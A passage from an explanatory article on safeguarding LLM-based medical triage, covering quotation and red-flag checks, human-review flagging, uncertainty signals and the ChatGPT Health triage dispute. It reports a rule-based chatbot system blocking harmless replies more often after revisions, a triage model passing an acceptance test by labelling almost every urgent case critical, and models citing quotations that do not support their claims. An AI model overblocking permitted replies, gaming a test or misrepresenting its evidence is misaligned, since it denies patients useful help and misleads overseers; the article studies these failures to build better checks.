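    if it matches only with unconfirmed findings: ask the patient about them
```

The program marks a doubtful finding "unconfirmed" instead of deleting it, because the symptom may be real. If the patient wrote "my chest has felt tight" and the model quotes "my chest feels tight", the quotation fails the check. Deleting the finding would also prevent any red-flag rule for chest tightness from triggering.

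The quotation check should ignore differences in letter case, symbols and formatting. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions about heart and diabetes guidelines and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source exactly, but another 23.9% matched once the program ignored these differences. The researchers also accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, but a triage program should reject them because "I have … chest pain" could come from "I have no chest pain".

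Negation is harder to check because patients also use negative words for symptoms they do have, as in "the pain won't go away," so a mismatch is a reason to ask the patient, not proof that the model was wrong. The program should do any unit conversion. If the patient writes 101.3°F, the model should copy that figure and the program should convert it to 38.5°C.

### A tight chest and a new tablet

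On Friday, March 13, 2026, a patient writes: "My chest has felt tight on and off since Tuesday. I started a new tablet on Thursday." The model's output names the tablet as the cause and recommends a routine appointment to discuss it.

| Finding | Model's entry | Model's quotation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tightness | Present | "My chest has felt tight" | Confirmed |
| Onset | Thursday | "on Thursday" | The time check changes it to Tuesday |
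| Cause | New tablet | "I started a new tablet" | The cause check rejects it |
| Temperature | 38.5°C | "temperature of 38.5" | The quotation check marks it unconfirmed |
| Triage level | Routine appointment | None | A red-flag rule raises it |

The temperature is the easiest error to catch because the quotation given for it isn't in the message. The program therefore leaves the temperature out of the summary and the advice.

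The wrong onset date passes the quotation check because the patient wrote "on Thursday". The time check catches the error by reading the time words in the same sentence as the symptom. "Since Tuesday" means March 10, so the program replaces the model's date with that one.

This correction has to come before the cause check. The model had dated the start of the tightness to Thursday, the same day the patient started the tablet, so without the correction the program would have had no grounds to reject the tablet as the cause. The tightness actually began two days earlier, so the tablet can't have started it. The program keeps the tablet in the record as a medicine because it could still have made the tightness worse.

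The last check concerns urgency. Zhou and Li labeled messages about chest pain of unclear severity as needing a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours, unless red flags suggested an emergency. If the service uses that as its minimum, the program raises a routine appointment to that level. It also prompts the patient to say whether their chest is tight now and whether they feel breathless, sweaty or faint, and a "yes" raises the level to emergency. Clinicians might reasonably set a higher minimum, since chest tightness that began this week and keeps returning can precede a heart attack.

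The model's explanation still gives the tablet as the cause, so the program can't send it. The program either has the model write a new explanation from the corrected record and checks that too, or uses text that clinicians wrote in advance. If the new explanation also fails, a person needs to handle the case.

The same-sentence rule works here only because the patient used two sentences. If they had written "My chest has felt tight since Tuesday and I started a new tablet on Thursday", the program would find two days in one sentence. It could store the onset as Tuesday to Thursday, but that range would no longer rule out the tablet as the cause, so asking the patient would be better. The cause check also needs dates or a stated order, so it can't help when the order is only implied, as when a patient says she forgot to mention her cough at the checkup where she got the drug.

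### An error that passes every check

Suppose the model instead records "stiff chest muscles", quotes "My chest has felt tight on and off since Tuesday", gives the onset as Tuesday and recommends care at home. The quotation is exact and the date is right. The record contains no number, negative or suspected cause to test. The red-flag rule covers chest tightness but not muscle stiffness, so it doesn't match, and the patient stays at home with what may be a heart problem.

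A developer could also run the red-flag rules on the message itself, looking for "chest" near "tight". That would catch this error, but it would also raise an alarm for someone whose chest muscles are tight after a workout.

Models often quote a real passage that doesn't support the finding. In the guideline study, Claude Opus 5 gave word-for-word quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, usually because the model had added something that wasn't in the quotation. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant woman should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but the passage it quoted gave only the dose and purpose, not the starting time.

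The 37.1% figure does not measure how often the model invented things, because most of its additions were in the source but not in the quotation. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. A two-sentence message from a patient has no other sections to search for support, so an addition there is much more likely to be invented.

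*EviDx* (2026) applies the same exact-match rule to evidence that a model extracts from case descriptions. Physicians rated the extracts as both relevant and useful for diagnosis in 91.8% of 1,545 judgments. But an extract can be relevant to a patient's case without supporting a particular finding, as when "My chest has felt tight" is cited for "stiff chest muscles".

### A fact-checker for hospital summaries

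Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) describe a more elaborate set of checks in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write discharge summaries, using records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A separate program that used no text-generating model then compared each summary with the patient's record.

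The program splits the summary and the record into single statements, each with a subject (such as a drug), an attribute (such as its dose), a value and a time. It then pairs every statement in the summary with the most similar one in the record and applies six checks.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Numbers | The summary gives a creatinine level of 1.2, the record 2.1 |
| Time | The summary has the fever ending before discharge, but it lasted until discharge |
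| Negation | The summary denies any antibiotics, but the patient had three days of them |
| Implication | The summary mentions pneumonia but not the antibiotics that normally follow |
| Mutual exclusivity | The patient is on a breathing tube and breathing room air unaided at the same time |
| Presence | The summary leaves out an important treatment |

The researchers tested the program on 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, which clinicians had also judged. The published results imply these counts:

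| | Program passed it | Program flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported statements (2,842) | 2,340 | 502 |
| Unsupported statements (944) | 288 | 656 |

The program caught about 69% of the unsupported statements and missed 288. Of the 1,158 statements it flagged, 43% were supported, which would create a lot of unnecessary work for a reviewer.

The article's main result is an F1 score of 0.856, which measures how well the checks identify supported statements. Three-quarters of the statements were supported, so a program that marked every statement as supported would have scored 0.858. The 69% figure is a much better measure of how well the checks work.

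Zeba and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time to see how much each contributed. Without the number check, for example, the share of supported statements that passed fell from 82% to 66%. This is puzzling because a statement has to pass every check, so removing one should let more statements through. Until somebody explains these figures, they are poor evidence about which checks matter most.

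The system was designed for summaries of long records, and parts of it don't suit triage well. A rule that pneumonia implies antibiotics makes sense after a hospital stay but not for someone at home who hasn't seen a doctor. The extraction step looks for clinical terms, and its common errors include dropping the time from a statement, which is the most important detail to keep for triage. The time check tests the order of events but not whether a suspected cause came before its effect. The researchers list causal checks as future work.

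It is also unclear which check would catch the invented temperature of 38.5. The number check needs a second value to compare, and the presence check, as defined, only looks for facts in the record that are missing from the summary. Requiring a quotation for every finding would catch the invented temperature.

### Red-flag overrides and AskDoc

Mancoridis and Hitzig give an example of the mistake that a red-flag rule should prevent. A person who took medication for heart disease wrote, "I get chest tightness sometimes", and asked whether it was anxiety. The model's reply focused on anxiety, which delayed urgent safety advice, according to the clinical assessment. A rule triggered by chest tightness in someone with known heart disease would put the urgent advice first, whatever explanation the model gave.

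The assessment describes this tightness as new, but the published message gives no onset, so a rule that required a recent onset would not match. For such a red flag, the rule should treat a missing onset as recent.

*System Architecture and Prospective Evaluation Protocol of AskDoc* (Madhav and Rajagopalan, 2026) describes a phone app that combines GPT-4o-mini with 117 programmed symptom patterns. If the model's answer conflicts with a safety rule, the app gives the more urgent recommendation.

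The pilot ran from January to May 2025 and covered 20 cases, some scripted and some from participants' own concerns. Physicians set the reference labels.

| Result | Rules alone | Rules and model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Under-triage | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Over-triage | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Missed red flags | 0 | 0 |

A difference of one case could easily be chance, as the article acknowledges. The rows also account for only 17 of the 20 cases with rules alone and 16 with the model. The pilot never tested the model without the rules, so it can't show what the override contributes.

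Madhav and Rajagopalan found no missed red flags and call this "perfect safety preservation", which is much too strong. They don't report how many of the 20 cases contained a red flag, and they excluded people who had emergency symptoms when they enrolled. Even if all 20 cases had contained one, a system that misses 14% of red flags would still have about a 5% chance of missing none.

The article also describes a larger planned evaluation but reports no results from it. In the first phase, a panel of clinicians will set the correct triage levels for a collection of vignettes. In the second, adults from partner clinics will use the app for four to eight weeks while independent clinicians look for under-triage. The second phase has no comparison group, so it could measure how often AskDoc under-triages but not whether the rules reduce under-triage.

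### The case against rules

The most obvious weakness of rules is unforeseen wording. Noora Health, a non-profit that answers medical questions from families in India over WhatsApp, has encountered this problem at scale. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes its system. A language model translates each message and extracts symptoms from a fixed vocabulary, and 231 rules written by clinicians decide whether the case is an emergency. The vocabulary links 745 ways of describing a symptom to 184 standard terms but still has gaps.

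| Message | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| A pregnant woman's blood pressure is 167 | The rule covered only women already enrolled as high-risk |
| The due date for an operation has passed at nine months | The vocabulary had no term for an overdue pregnancy |
| What should one do if a baby's lungs swell in the fifth month? | The model took a hypothetical question for the mother's own breathlessness |
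| Bleeding hasn't stopped a month after a cesarean | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding, which was too broad |

The clinicians and engineers could trace each mistake to a particular step, which is an advantage over a model that makes the whole decision. But this takes continual work. The clinicians have added 48 rules since the system went live in June 2026, and guideline revisions add more work.

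Even a large, well-maintained set of rules can give wrong answers when a message lacks detail. ALLMTS was right on 95% of 566 scenarios written for its own guidelines, but Janiszewski and colleagues found it right on 58% and 41% of two outside sets of vignettes. Clinical experts judged that the vignettes lacked detail and that a nurse would have had to ask a question first. The team is now developing a version that can record an answer as unknown and ask the caller.

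Rules can also conflict. If red-flag rules can only raise the urgency level, the program can always resolve a conflict by applying the most urgent one. But a broad rule can then override an exception. For example, one ALLMTS guideline question about blood in vomit makes an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. If a developer adds a rule that sends anyone with blood in their vomit to the emergency department, it cancels that exception, and nobody may notice.

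Software can search for such problems before release. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) worked with two trainee clinical psychologists on four rules for mental-health chatbots, including one that requires a crisis line in any reply to a person in crisis. A solver, a program that proves logical statements, confirmed seven properties of the rules, and a separate test ran through all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. These checks can show that rules are consistent with one another, but not that they are medically right or that the model extracted the facts correctly.

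The same study shows how rules can become too cautious. The system assumes the worst whenever a fact is uncertain. The team tested it on 500 prompts that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless. After the team revised the rules and the instructions for extracting facts, the share of replies the system blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. The rule changes accounted for a net six of the 50 extra blocked replies. The rest came from the new extraction instructions, so a developer reviewing only the rules would have missed most of the problem.

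The equivalent in triage is over-triage. At Noora Health, nurses marked 17.8% of the system's emergency alerts as unnecessary. The true share is probably higher. On a test set of 427 messages, 38% of the alerts were false, even though a third of the messages in the set were real emergencies. Jagga and colleagues note that nurses working under time pressure don't always correct the system accurately.

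A raise-only rule is especially easy to approve by mistake because it can never fail a test that counts only missed emergencies. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a similar problem in a Kinyarwanda triage project that has never been used with patients. The acceptance test required only that the model recognize critical cases, and one version passed while labeling almost every urgent case critical.

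### Older symptom checkers

Symptom checkers are much older than today's chatbots, and their record is a reason not to rely on programmed triage alone. In 2015, Semigran and colleagues tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes. The checkers gave the right triage advice 57% of the time and listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time.

Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, repeated the test in 2020 with 22 apps and the same vignettes. They added details the apps might ask for, such as when the main complaint began. The median app was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 59.1% in 2015.

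The apps had become less cautious but no more accurate. Among those that could recommend self-care, over-triage was nearly three times as common as under-triage in 2015. By 2020 the two were about equally common, and the apps missed more than 40% of emergencies.

These results are now old, and the triage labels they were scored against are partly subjective, as the group behind the vignettes acknowledges in an appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis*. The 57% counts only cases given exactly the correct triage level, so the comparable figure for AskDoc is 65%. Madhav and Rajagopalan instead compare it with AskDoc's 95% "safe" triage, which also counts over-triaged cases.

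A more recent comparison also gives little reason to expect rules alone to improve accuracy. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested two versions of a patient-facing triage tool. One used a language model to set the urgency, and the other used a statistical model and rule-structured questions. The second was more consistent and concise, but not clearly better at triage. The versions also ran on different language models, so the study can't isolate the effect of the rules.

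### Limiting the model instead of replacing it

Much of this criticism applies to systems that rely only on rules. In the procedure above, the model still reads the message, so nobody has to anticipate every way a patient might describe a tight chest. If no red-flag rule matches, the model's triage level stands. A gap in the rules therefore leaves the patient no worse off than with the model alone, provided that staff don't trust the model's output more because a program has checked it.

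There is good evidence that written rules help a model. Noora Health's first system gave the model a list of danger signs and caught 56.5% of emergencies in the test set. When the researchers put the clinicians' rules in the prompt instead, the system caught 83.7%. When a program applied the rules to symptoms the model had extracted, it caught 81.0%, which is not clearly different from 83.7%. In ALLMTS, the model was right 47% of the time without the guideline, 90% with the guideline's text in the prompt, and 95% when a program chose the triage level from the model's answers.

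So most of the gain comes from having the rules at all, and a developer could get much of it with a longer prompt. The advantage of a separate program is that it applies a rule the same way every time, which a language model may not do. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the rule about crisis lines and asked it to judge 65 replies that already contained one. Its output wrongly called for a crisis line in 55 of them. When they asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a crisis line, it answered correctly for 54, so it could detect the crisis lines but misapplied the rule.

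Rules that can only raise the triage level, however, would have left in place all the over-triage that ALLMTS removed. But ALLMTS relies on complete notes from nurses, so a patient-facing tool should accept some over-triage from the model and try to reduce it by asking better questions.

Red-flag rules cause extra visits. A rule is worth having if the share of the cases it raises that needed the higher triage level is more than 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). This is the same threshold as for vague symptom times, and *r* is again how many times worse under-triage is than over-triage.

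Suppose the chest-tightness rule raises 50 cases a month from a routine appointment to review within 24 to 48 hours, and clinicians find that five of them (10%) needed it. If the clinicians consider under-triage 20 times as bad as over-triage, the threshold is about 4.8% and the rule is worth keeping. If they consider it only five times as bad, the threshold is 16.7% and they should narrow the rule, perhaps to people over a certain age or with heart disease. The count should include only cases whose level the rule changed, because a rule that mostly matches patients the model had already sent to emergency care may look accurate while changing almost no triage levels.

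## Flagging doubtful outputs for human review

A program can detect a missing quotation or conflicting dates without being able to tell which version is right. The system then needs to flag the output, which means marking it after generation to be held back, handled differently or sent to a person.

### What a flag should trigger

When an output is flagged, the system can ask the patient another question, raise the triage level, hold the message or send the output to a nurse for review. The right choice depends on the problem that triggered the flag.

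| Problem | First action | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing time | Ask the patient | Use the more urgent of the possible levels and alert a nurse |
| Unsupported detail | Hold the message and remove the detail, or ask the patient about it if it could change the level | A nurse compares the record with the patient's words |
| Conflict | Ask the patient which version is right | A nurse reviews it, and the more urgent version stands meanwhile |
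| Possible emergency | Raise the level and send the advice at once | A nurse calls the patient |

Holding a message works well when it contains an invented detail, because the program can often remove the detail and send a corrected version within seconds. In a possible emergency, however, the program must send the advice immediately, and a nurse can check the record afterwards.

A flagged case still needs a triage level while it awaits review. Under the labeling guideline Zhou and Li used, annotators could mark a message as lacking information and name what was missing, such as how long a symptom had lasted. They still had to assign a level, and they chose the more urgent one when two neighboring levels were plausible.

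For some cases, seeing how symptoms change over time is more useful than asking another question. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician declined to assign a triage level to one case because it required "a time element" to show whether the symptoms were subsiding. The model and two model judges had all assigned one. In such a case, a service could tell the patient which changes would make it urgent and contact them again a few hours later.

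If a developer lets the model decide when a case needs human review, the decision can depend heavily on which model is used. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra the same 200 descriptions of synthetic patients, most of them incomplete. Each model could name a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 cases. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had every available fact.

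Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, diagnose or abstain. Compared with that version, the three-way choice avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of 105 right ones. It also introduced new mistakes, so the number of wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30. The study concerns diagnosis and did not define the best action for each case, but it is still a good reason to have a program do the routing, as in the table, rather than the model.

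### Which signals catch a confident error

The most dangerous error for a flagging system is one that the model makes confidently every time.

| Signal | Raises a flag when | Can it catch such an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed rule | The output breaks a programmed condition | Yes, if a rule covers the error |
| Repeated answers | The same model gives different answers | No |
| Token probabilities | The model gave its own words a low probability | No |
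| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers differ in meaning | No |
| Two models | The models give different answers | Only if the second model doesn't share the error |
| Abstention | The model declines to answer | No |

A rule can flag an output no matter how confident the model is. If the model writes "gradual onset" for the numb hand in every run, each output will still fail a rule that requires a quotation about the onset.

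The next three signals measure the model's uncertainty. A developer can run the same prompt ten times and flag the case if the answers differ. This works when the model writes "yesterday" in one run and "last week" in the next, but not when it repeats the same guess. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked only at errors that models had made with high confidence and found that 68.4% recurred identically. That restriction explains much of the difference between the two figures, but those are the most important errors to flag.

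Token probabilities are cheaper because they need only one run. A common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose a model writes "two days ago" with probabilities of 0.60 for "two", 0.95 for "days" and 0.99 for "ago":

Score = (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.99)^(1/3) ≈ 0.83

The two predictable words hide the doubt about the number, so a developer should look at the token that carries the fact.

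A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues tested five pretrained models, and versions of them trained further to follow instructions, on 22,267 factual questions. Among answers with a score of at least 0.95, about 3% to 4% were wrong for the pretrained models and 11% to 26% for the instruction-trained ones, which are the kind triage tools normally use. These were small models answering trivia questions, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest models or to questions about symptoms.

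Semantic entropy improves on a simple comparison of repeated answers by ignoring differences in wording. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they spread:

Semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Each *p* is the share of answers in one group. If six of ten answers mean "gradual" and four mean "sudden", the entropy is about 0.97. If all ten mean "gradual", it is 0, even if the wording differs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented semantic entropy as a way to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They didn't claim that it detects consistent errors.

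Later tests by Huang and colleagues show the effect of that limit. For the pretrained models, semantic entropy had a 78% chance of ranking a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. For the instruction-trained versions, the chance was 51%, about the same as a coin toss. They drew their repeated samples for high-confidence errors, which are the hardest for this method to detect, so it may do better on ordinary answers.

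Semantic entropy is also a poor way to detect a missing onset. In the test by Srivastava and colleagues, entropy was slightly lower for more complete histories, but completeness accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of uncertainty scores depends on the medical specialty and the type of question. A threshold that works for rashes may therefore fail for chest pain.

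Zhou and Li tested whether disagreement between two models could flag doubtful outputs. They simulated a service that accepts a triage level only when both models agree and sends every other case to a person. Depending on the pair of models, people would have had to check 32% to 43% of 300 messages. When both models chose home care, they were right 91% to 98% of the time, but when both chose review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

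Most of the mistakes in that second group were over-triage. When two models wrongly agree on home care, the error is always under-triage, and each pair made between one and seven of these errors. Zhou and Li suggest that a service could accept agreement on home care if staff audit the results. They simulated human reviewers who were always right, so their result is an upper limit on the benefit.

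### Models that rarely decline

A model can also flag its own output by declining to answer. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain". The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

Developers can improve abstention a little by giving models an explicit option to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that this made abstention safer, while larger models and advanced prompting brought little improvement. The wording of the option also matters. In *CLEAR* (2026), models that had to choose between one wrong answer and a request for help asked for help only 36% of the time on average, less than the 50% expected from random choice.

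A model that performs well doesn't necessarily abstain when it should. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) tested models as graders of written answers. The two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained, so using abstention to flag doubtful grades would have sent none of their mistakes to a human reviewer.

None of these tests involved filling in a triage record, but the model in the Dutch hospital study also supplied most of the missing onsets.

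### The daily review load

To use invented numbers, suppose a triage service receives 10,000 messages a day and 3% of the model's outputs contain a serious error. The service correctly flags 80% of these outputs for review, but it also flags 10% of the sound ones.

- Of the 300 outputs with an error, the system flags 240 and passes 60.
- Of the 9,700 sound outputs, it flags 970.
- About 20% of the flags are right (240 of 1,210).
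- At two minutes each, reviewing the flags takes about 40 hours.

Reviewing the flagged outputs would take at least five nurses a full day, and they would find no serious error in four out of five cases. The service can change this by moving the threshold at which the system flags an output.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Sound outputs flagged | Flags a day | Flags that are right | Errors that pass | Review time |
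|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 3% | 471 | 38% | 120 | 16 hours |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 1,210 | 20% | 60 | 40 hours |
| Loose | 95% | 30% | 3,195 | 9% | 15 | 107 hours |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 60 more errors, each of which takes about 12 extra reviews. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one catches another 45, but each takes about 44 extra reviews, or an hour and a half of a nurse's time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the nurse would be doing.

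Improving the model makes patients safer, but it also gives the nurses even more false alarms for every real error. If errors fall from 3% to 1% of outputs and the flag works as before, only about 7% of flags mark real errors.

These calculations assume that reviewers correct every error the system flags. If they miss a quarter of the 240 flagged errors, 120 errors a day reach patients instead of 60. Alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after many false ones, makes such oversights more likely. A brief search in December 2026 found no study that measured alert fatigue among clinicians who review flagged triage messages.

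### Evidence from real patient messages

The closest evidence concerns the number of alerts. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 tools on 2,000 messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Physicians judged that 165 of the messages (8.2%) contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a problem in pregnancy.

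No tool or combination of tools reached both 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the target for working without a clinician. General language models did poorly as the only screen. When prompted to err toward escalation, GPT-5.5 caught 32.1% of the hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 29.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1.8%.

Two methods met the researchers' target for use with clinician review. The first was a simple statistical model of the words in a message, with a threshold set to catch most hazards. The second sent a message to a clinician if at least two of the 13 tools flagged it.

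| Per 1,000 messages | Word-based screen | At least two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 729 | 878 |
| Flags that were right | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| Hazards missed | 12 | 5 |

The second arrangement caught 93.9% of the hazards, but it flagged 87.8% of all messages. Choosing 87.8% of messages at random would have caught about 87.8% of the hazards, so the tools added little. At two minutes a message, clinicians would need about 29 hours to review the flagged messages, compared with about 33 hours for all messages.

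The number of tools that flagged a message was more useful for deciding which messages to read first. Hazards appeared in 4.1% of messages flagged by at most one tool and in 25% of those flagged by seven or more. A clinician who started with the second group would find hazards sooner, although three-quarters of those messages were false alarms.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found a similar pattern when experts audited an automatic checker. Problems that the checker flagged in all four versions of a system were true hallucinations 56.4% of the time, compared with 26% for those flagged in only one. But a service that ignored problems with fewer than four flags would miss 28 of the 59 true hallucinations. It therefore makes more sense for reviewers to start with the problems that have the most flags than to leave the others out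 of the queue.

Basu and colleagues didn't measure clinicians' time or whether they stayed attentive. The patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as typical adults on Medicaid, and each tool received a single message and couldn't ask questions. The results are strong evidence that flags can create heavy workloads, but another service could have a very different alert rate.

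### What the reviewer should see

A nurse with two minutes to review a case needs to find the doubtful point immediately. The screen for the man with the numb hand might look like this.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Patient's words | "My right hand went numb the other day and it's still clumsy." |
| Doubtful field | Onset: "gradual" |
| Reason for the flag | He didn't write how the numbness began |
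| Already sent | Emergency warning signs, and a question about sudden onset at 7:05 p.m.; no reply |
| Time limit | 7:15 p.m., when the system will send advice to seek emergency care |

Putting the patient's words before the model's version reduces the risk of automation bias in the nurse who reads them. The reason given for the flag should identify what to check, which neither an entropy score of 0.93 nor a long list of gaps does. One sample record from Zhou and Li lists vital signs, duration, severity and clinical history as missing, but the nurse mainly needs to know which missing fact could change the triage level.

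The screen should let the nurse call the patient. It should also let her record "can't tell" so that she doesn't feel pressured to guess.

The time limit needs a default action because a queue can grow faster than nurses can clear it. If nobody responds by 7:15 p.m., the system should send the man the more urgent advice rather than keep him waiting or release the original answer. The service should also count how often this happens, since frequent timeouts mean that many flagged answers are not being reviewed.

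### When no clinician is present

When a consumer chatbot flags a doubtful answer, nobody is there to review it. The chatbot can raise the triage level, show a warning or ask another question, though the patient may leave before answering. A warning that the answer "may be unreliable" leaves the patient to make the decision they wanted help with.

Raising the urgency level for every flagged case also shifts the burden of false alarms to patients and hospitals. In the hypothetical service above, the middle threshold would wrongly flag 970 people a day. Nurses would need about 32 hours to review those flags, but if the service raised the level without review, up to 970 people a day would receive advice that is too urgent.

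Unflagged errors are worse because nobody downstream can notice them. In Harada's self-triage test, a check for disagreement would have missed most of the under-triaged red-flag cases at the low-randomness setting. In a separate field for what to do if symptoms got worse, the model also often advised less than emergency care.

A fixed rule could have flagged many of these answers because they combined urgent timing with a mild action. With no nurse to resolve that contradiction, the chatbot should ask the user about danger signs if it can do so quickly. If the user doesn't reply or the reply is unclear, it should give the more urgent advice and the number of a nurse line or emergency service.

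## Testing a triage system for both errors

A service has to know how often its system under-triages before it can decide which outputs nurses should review. The measured rate depends heavily on how the service runs the test, as a dispute over OpenAI's ChatGPT Health shows.

### The ChatGPT Health dispute

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and lab results. They ran the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care such as poor insurance, and whether the message included someone's opinion of the symptoms. They collected all 960 answers between January 9 and 11, 2026, when ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini.

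Three physicians set the reference labels on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. When the emergency department was the only correct level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%).

Those 64 answers come from only two scenarios. A worsening asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and early diabetic ketoacidosis for the other five. In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the tool chose the emergency department in all 128 answers. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which announced the study, reports that the tool under-triaged more than half of the emergency cases but doesn't mention that those cases came from two scenarios.

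The tool also over-triaged in 83 of its 128 answers about patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

The study's odds ratio of 11.7, another of its main results, is easy to misread. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome under two conditions, and 1 means no difference. The outcome was any change in the triage level, up or down, in cases where the physicians accepted two neighboring levels. The level changed in 32 of 240 answers when the message included an opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and in 8 of 240 when it didn't. These counts alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The 11.7 comes from a statistical model that also accounts for differences between cases.

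Some of the opinions were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care, so the 11.7 doesn't measure how often reassurance from a friend leads to less urgent advice. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with an opinion (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

### The reply about format

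The prompt in that study required the tool to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose a level even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 51.6% depends on this format. In an earlier version of the article, they blamed the format instead of the models.

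The researchers first tested five models on 17 of their own scenarios. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% when the models replied freely to messages written like a patient's. For the asthma scenario, they also kept the text the same and changed only the form of the answer. The table gives the number of runs in which each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
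|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Forcing the models to answer with a letter clearly caused errors in three of them. The ban on questions had no comparable effect when the researchers tested it separately.

The pattern changed with the original study's asthma text and full prompt. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 versions of the symptoms-only case, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven. A model that handles one description of an asthma attack well can therefore fail on another.

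Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran all 60 original vignettes, without the added opinions or barriers, through six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column covers the four vignettes used to calculate the 51.6%.

| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
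| Original | Full exam-style format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, requiring a letter answer improved the scores. Most of the extra under-triage in free-text answers comes from converting them into a triage level. The models typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. The scale has no level for "today", so two model judges had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". Every answer they counted as under-triage got the 24-to-48-hour label.

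Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health often gave the wrong triage level for one kind of asthma attack and sometimes for early ketoacidosis, but they didn't show that it misses half of all emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the format can triple the measured rate on the same four vignettes. However, they didn't test ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

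The asthma vignette with test results is strong evidence that format alone doesn't explain the failures. With the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16. The six models received only the plain version of the message, but ChatGPT Health got that version wrong too.

The symptoms-only asthma vignette is more doubtful. All six models had trouble with it in every format. Three physicians set its label, but a fourth, who audited the answers, didn't think emergency care was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

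### A look inside open models

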